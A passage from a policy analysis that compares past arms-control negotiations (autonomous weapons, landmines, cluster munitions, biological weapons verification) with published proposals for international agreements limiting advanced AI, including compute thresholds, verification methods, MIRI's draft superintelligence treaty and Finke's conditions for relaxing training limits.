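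The majority had also shown in advance that it might settle for less. Switzerland told the September meeting that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding elements, and almost the same combination appeared on Friday night. France said the mandate could be for negotiations but it would work towards whatever could win consensus. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere, which made a walkout less credible. The American delegation had spoken in September of "the elaboration of an instrument", close to the verb and object the conference adopted. The similarity suggests that the United States could easily accept the final text, though it does not prove that the United States supplied the wording.

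These arguments concern different parts of the outcome. Russia's veto probably ruled out a promise of a binding treaty. The availability of weaker wording may have determined whether states would "negotiate" or "elaborate", and whether the mandate would mention prohibitions. The weaker wording matters politically, because a government can more easily drag out a process that nobody calls a negotiation. Its legal effect is smaller, since Russia could have blocked a binding result in 2028 under either wording.

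The decision rule mattered more than the wording. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough to adopt a mandate if all 128 parties had voted. The 98 states in the campaign's count could have passed one, provided that all of them were CCW parties and that those only open to negotiations had voted in favour. Russia and the United States could still have refused to join any resulting treaty.

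The November result matches the earlier prediction that talks will end close to a weak alternative if it remains available and any state can block agreement. It does not show that the alternative caused the result, because a veto alone would produce the same pattern. The September report is more informative because governments kept the question of legal form apart from the substance for three years, and in that time settled a definition they had long failed to agree on. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate can hide such points of agreement. Postponing the choice of legal form probably helped governments find them, but delegates then had to settle that choice in the final week, with no more agreement on it than in 2018.

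### Mines and cluster munitions outside the consensus forum

Campaigners often compare autonomous weapons with landmines, which governments first restricted in the CCW and then banned elsewhere, as CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* points out. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to stricter limits on mines but not to a ban. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austria drafted a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines.

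At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, two-thirds of the delegations could adopt a text. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and more time before the ban applied, but withdrew its proposals when it could not find enough support. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked any text that left them out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

Governments followed a similar path on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban in 2006, so Norway started separate talks. In Wellington in February 2008, several governments, including Britain, France and Germany, wanted to soften the draft treaty. The organisers collected the proposed amendments in a separate document and sent the draft unchanged to the final conference in Dublin. Supporters of the softer options could still propose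 them there, but had to argue for each one. They still won some concessions. The convention exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten small bombs, and members may fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions.

| | CCW mine protocol, 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds if consensus failed | Two-thirds if consensus failed |
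| Main obligation | Limits on use and design | Complete ban | Complete ban on a defined class |
| Parties in 2026 | About 105 | About 160 | About 110 |
| United States, Russia and China | All parties | None | None |

The mine ban has about 55 more member states than the weaker protocol, but it lacks some states that the protocol attracted. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea also accepted the protocol but neither ban. Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, while countries outside it hold perhaps 50 million, about half of them Russian. On these rough figures, the treaty eliminated around half of the combined total. It has probably influenced some countries outside it too. The United States, for example, used almost no anti-personnel mines for decades after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

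The missing states became a greater problem when the threat of war increased, because a state that has given up a weapon may reconsider if its neighbour still has it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the danger from Russia. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in 2025.

CCW members also tried to reach the states outside the cluster munitions ban. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States argued that it would cover countries with most of the world's stocks. About 50 governments rejected it because it was weaker than the existing ban and might make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They were able to refuse because most of them already had a stronger treaty, an alternative that supporters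 of an autonomous weapons treaty did not have in November 2026.

The two bans were strong only partly because their first drafts were strong. The organisers also invited governments that broadly shared their aim, and the voting rule prevented a few objectors from removing the central prohibition. Under a consensus rule, parts of the same draft would probably have been bracketed, as they were in Schialer's. Supporters also chose to ban weapons that many armies could do without. By contrast, governments are investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and some that use them in current wars would be reluctant to give them up.

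A group of willing states could still write a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly vote suggests that many countries might join. But without the United States, Russia and China, the treaty would leave much of the development and use of these weapons unregulated, at least at first. Its effect on those three countries would depend on whether it made the weapons harder to sell or defend in public, as the mine ban did to some extent.

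## Option catalogues for agreements on advanced AI

The absence of major powers would be an even greater problem for an agreement on advanced AI, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose systems. Governments have not opened formal negotiations on limiting these systems, but researchers have been writing option menus for such talks since at least 2023. Some have surveyed the available choices, some have drafted complete treaties, and some have designed agreements that would start modestly and become stricter later.

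Most of the menus rely on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Compute is therefore one of the few features of an AI model that a foreign inspector might be able to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained above a compute threshold. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

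### Surveys of institutions and verification methods

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies. The two legal scholars sort them into seven models by what the body would do:

- build scientific consensus
- build political consensus and set norms
- coordinate national policies
- enforce standards or restrictions
- stabilise crises and respond to emergencies
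- carry out joint research
- distribute benefits or access to AI

Maas and Villalobos set out criticisms of each model and leave open whether a new body should decide by consensus or by majority. But they focus on new institutions, which excludes three other approaches: regulating AI at home and relying on the effects abroad, applying existing international law, and giving existing organisations more to do. They warn that governments have tended to prefer the last two, so a delegate who considered only the seven models would overlook the options governments are most likely to choose.

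*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check that states are following whatever rules they agree on. Several of the researchers work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They describe six "layers" of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

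Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. Governments would need little preparation to set up the three that rely on people, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. States could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The survey covers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, and it leaves the choice of rule to others. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that states could verify a limit perfectly and still fail to address the danger.

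Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how inspectors might check a limit on training:

1. They locate the chips, using declarations, inspections and monitoring of chip factories.
2. They exclude data centres that could not support a large training run.
3. Each remaining data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors test the register, for example by re-running samples of the work.
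4. The data centre shows that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

The second step is harder than it looks because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and governments deeply involved in AI development. Most of their technical methods need years of research, though inspectors with physical access to data centres could often manage without them.

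### A complete draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. By superintelligence it means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Four of its researchers published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². MIRI's *Summary* describes the other main provisions of the 15 articles:

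- Owners of more than 16 advanced chips would have to move them to monitored facilities.
- States would restrict research that makes AI training much more efficient or makes violations harder to detect.
- A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimity, with a technical body to update the thresholds.
- As a last resort, states could carry out targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

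The draft counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 1,000 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Sixteen, which an owner could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about five years to reach that limit but would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in under three weeks.

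MIRI's limit is also below the scale that Baker and colleagues cover in their survey. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times what MIRI would allow. To enforce the limit, a government would have to detect much smaller training runs than those in the survey.

The treaty is a single draft, so it leaves few choices open. Negotiators could change the thresholds or add members to the council, but the draft rules out an international project to build superintelligence and a race to build it first. Scher and colleagues assume that leaders have come to fear superintelligence, that training it still requires large numbers of chips, and that researchers may need decades to make it safe. They also expect a coalition including both the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join. They concede the political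 will does not exist today.

### Designs that work in stages

A framework convention sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols, as the climate convention did. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider one for AI. They worry that American allies and a group of countries led by China might otherwise write separate, conflicting treaties. A broad convention could attract both groups by promising work on safety and a share of the benefits, while postponing their disputes. It would also give scientists more time to study the risks before governments commit to detailed rules.

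The main risk is that the protocols arrive too late or not at all. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Biosafety Protocol 10 years after the biodiversity convention, but the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. Governments may also do no more than the vague first text requires. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid that includes specific obligations from the start wherever states already agree. This design assumes that the remaining obligations can safely wait, which they themselves question.

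Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could train powerful models only if the models passed safety checks. Two of the three researchers work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit any model above it. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development. Unlike some earlier proposals, the treaty would not exempt an international research laboratory.

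The treaty depends on tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet design tests that would certify a model as safe. The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which suggests that development stops if they are unsure. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development continues if they are unsure. Negotiators would have to choose one of these defaults, and if tests remain as poor as they are now, that choice could decide most cases.

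### When to relax a limit on training

A treaty that limits training also needs a rule for when to raise the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most only explained how a member could leave. Finke therefore compares seven approaches to relaxing a limit on training compute, using four criteria:

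- **Accuracy** is how well a condition reflects whether the dangers have really been dealt with, even if companies try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability** is whether all the parties can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much freedom a state keeps to leave if it changes its mind.
- **Precedent** is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

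| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
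| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but companies could spend its last years preparing to expand as soon as it expired. A clause that lets parties leave after extraordinary events invites disagreement about which events qualify. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal. If the limit ended after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident. A quiet period under the limit would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

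"Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge it, or requiring a specific achievement, such as a capable model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In one public challenge of this kind, several testers defeated all ten test cases within five days. Finke gives preparedness the only high grade for accuracy, but does not recommend a specific test.

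Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The paper does not add up the grades, but a rough calculation that counts low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3 shows how much the ranking matters. If the four criteria have equal weight, the fixed time limit comes first, with 9 points out of 12. If they have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 out of 30, and the fixed time limit scores 19.

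The recommendation combines several of the conditions. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. The plan therefore relies heavily on deferring the decision. Finke could not grade this option for accuracy because that depends on the conditions the organisation writes.

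### How the assumptions shape the recommendation

Much of the problem of when to relax a limit comes from the choice of what to limit. Finke assumes that the agreement limits compute, which makes relaxation simple to describe, because the parties only have to raise a number. But compute is a rough proxy for danger, so a limit that makes sense today may block harmless models later. An agreement that directly banned dangerous abilities, such as a system copying itself without human help, might not need a relaxation rule at all. Finke prefers compute because nobody can yet define or test those abilities reliably enough.

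A second assumption is that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke argues that a larger lead would allow the parties to put more weight on accuracy, if the leading country mainly wanted to reduce the risks. By the same reasoning, a smaller lead would make verifiability more important, because each side would be more afraid of a dispute over whether the condition had been met, and that would favour a fixed time limit. How much seven months matters also depends on how fast the technology is moving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, so a seven-month lead may mean a larger gap in ability than it used to.

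Finke bases the notice period on a third assumption, that a country outside the agreement might catch up by acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke sets the notice period at four months to let members leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice because it is meant to protect everyone from the member that leaves. During that time, the other members can make sure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

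Finally, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A less worried government would care more about its freedom to leave and might reject the plan. The evidence for this assumption includes a 2023 statement that leading AI figures in both countries signed, but most signatories could not commit a government to anything.

### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

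Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at their limit could be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect. The table shows how three assumed rates of improvement would affect a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | A 10²⁴ run after five years would match today's run of | Years until it would match today's run of 10²⁶ |
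|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |

At the middle rate, even if the parties never raised the threshold, Finke's five-year agreement would end up allowing models more than 200 times beyond the original threshold in today's terms. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold capabilities steady, but Finke's menu contains only conditions for raising it. MIRI's draft tries to address this by restricting research on more efficient training and letting the technical body change the thresholds. However, a small team working on algorithms would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a building full of chips.

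In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A 2023 American executive order had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would initially have used the same threshold. That threshold would have missed most of these models.

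backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the figures bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, one proposal for an international slowdown, would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller and unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

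The statement shows how badly outsiders can misjudge the compute behind a leading model. Negotiators who set a threshold from public estimates could therefore be wrong about which models it would cover. The statement does not show that MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ is too high, because that threshold is a hundred times lower than the figure Anthropic gave.

### What happened to the biological weapons catalogue

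The surveys of AI verification have a close precedent. In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts to examine possible ways of verifying it "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The convention, which dates from 1972, has 189 parties but no inspection system. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a large secret weapons programme after joining.

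The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and assessed 21 measures. Some could be done remotely, such as monitoring scientific publications, requiring declarations and using satellites. Others involved visiting laboratories to interview staff, inspect equipment or take samples. For each measure, the experts considered what information it would produce, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could be useful.

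The catalogue helped start negotiations. A special conference in 1994 set up a group to draft a binding protocol, and talks began the next year. By early 2001 the draft ran to more than 200 pages and still had many bracketed passages. Tóth, who also chaired these talks, replaced it with a compromise text in March. In July the United States rejected both that text and the whole approach. Its delegation said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system.

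The experts had identified both of those problems eight years earlier, so the catalogue did not fail for lack of information. Their mandate separated the technical question of what each measure could do from the political question of how much intrusion governments would accept in return. Baker and colleagues separate the questions in a similar way, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the political will exists. Both surveys could therefore describe the technology correctly without leading to an agreement.

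AI may be easier to verify than biology in one respect, because training a leading model still requires many expensive chips, which inspectors can count much as they count missiles. A laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample with ordinary equipment. Baker and colleagues also look for methods that would reveal a violation without exposing a company's models or data, which, if they work, would address one of the objections the United States raised in 2001. Verifying MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would be much more like verifying limits on biological work, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of research that a few people can do almost anywhere.

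### Applying the earlier findings

Forecasts of AI policy are in much the same position as the American ozone analysis before scientists compared it with other models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports projections from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. The group projects that a waiting period of 60–90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop the next one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Chinese officials have little reason to rely on them until modellers in several countries have tested the same options. Even then, the Paris experiment suggests that negotiators might change their expectations only a little.

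MIRI's draft resembles the single texts of the law of the sea conference, but MIRI wrote it before negotiations rather than after years of them. It has no chair to defend it and no rule that makes its wording hard to change. Governments are therefore more likely to use it as a source of clauses than as a basis for talks. MIRI also suggests a gradual path that begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This might build trust, but it also makes it easy for a reluctant government to stop at that first promise. In the five-state example, the reluctant state would not accept as strong an agreement once a weak one was in force.

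The proposals also have different defaults. Under Finke's plan, the limit ends after five years unless the parties agree on something else, so a state that wants to resume training can refuse to agree. The final cut in the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, took effect unless a large majority stopped it. MIRI's draft has no end date, and its technical body can change most definitions unless the council objects. These defaults protect the limit much better, but governments may be less willing to sign an agreement that is so hard to end.

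A compute threshold applies the same number to everyone, as the uniform minimum did in the Munich experiment. That minimum lost much of its effect when it was not enforced. Finke assumes that states could not stop one another from training larger models and would comply mainly to protect their reputations, so a compute threshold would be closer to the unenforced minimum.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a compute threshold, this measure reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,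 wants to cooperate on shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss would need other safeguards.

A number that looks strict may also have little effect. Lifland's group projects that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

### Few leading states, fast change and military value

Unlike in the earlier cases, two countries could agree on a useful limit on AI by themselves. Two delegations could compare options much faster than the more than 180 at the plastics talks, so a long menu would cause less delay. But each country would have a veto, and no coalition of other states could replace either of them. The more reluctant country would set the limit, as Underdal's law predicts, unless the other could offer it something in return.

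The United States and China would also have to see the deal as fair. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China might object to a compute limit for a similar reason if American companies could keep using the stronger models they had already trained. Scher and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that the United States would have to give up its lead.

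Hatz nevertheless finds a use for failed proposals. The shock of the atomic bomb led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider plans that would normally have seemed extreme. A prepared draft could matter more after a similar shock than it does now, since officials would have little time to write one. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their draft.

AI changes so quickly that delay does more harm than in most earlier talks. Negotiators spent nine years on the law of the sea, and the seabed hardly changed in that time. A menu of AI thresholds could become obsolete between two conferences. That is a reason to choose a rule that experts can update quickly, but governments will be reluctant to let experts change a rule that affects their security.

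AI's military value adds to that reluctance. A country that kept using CFCs gained at most a commercial advantage, whereas one that secretly trained a much stronger AI model might gain a military one. Governments will therefore demand stronger verification than they did for ozone, but may refuse the inspections it requires. In the autonomous weapons talks, several leading military powers resisted binding rules even on systems less general than advanced AI models.

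### Official processes that could take up the menus

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance in August 2025, following a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 experts will assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI every year without prescribing policy. Governments will discuss the results at the dialogue's meetings, planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could compare different limits on AI much as UNEP's scientists compared controls on CFCs. But its mandate excludes military uses, and it started with less scientific agreement than the UN climate panel had. Maas and Villalobos cite the objection that the climate panel followed almost two decades of international assessments.

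On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a more political proposal, calling on governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose would fit under independent checks. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and usually produces declarations rather than treaties. The announcement included no compute threshold or other numerical limit.

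Direct talks between the United States and China would suit MIRI's draft best. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lifland wants the United States to pause its own AI research to show China it is serious, then negotiate a longer slowdown.

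There is no public sign that any of these processes has adopted one of the catalogues as a basis for negotiation. Compute thresholds have become law, but through domestic measures such as the EU's AI Act, which Scholefield and colleagues cite as a precedent for an international agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention contains no such threshold.
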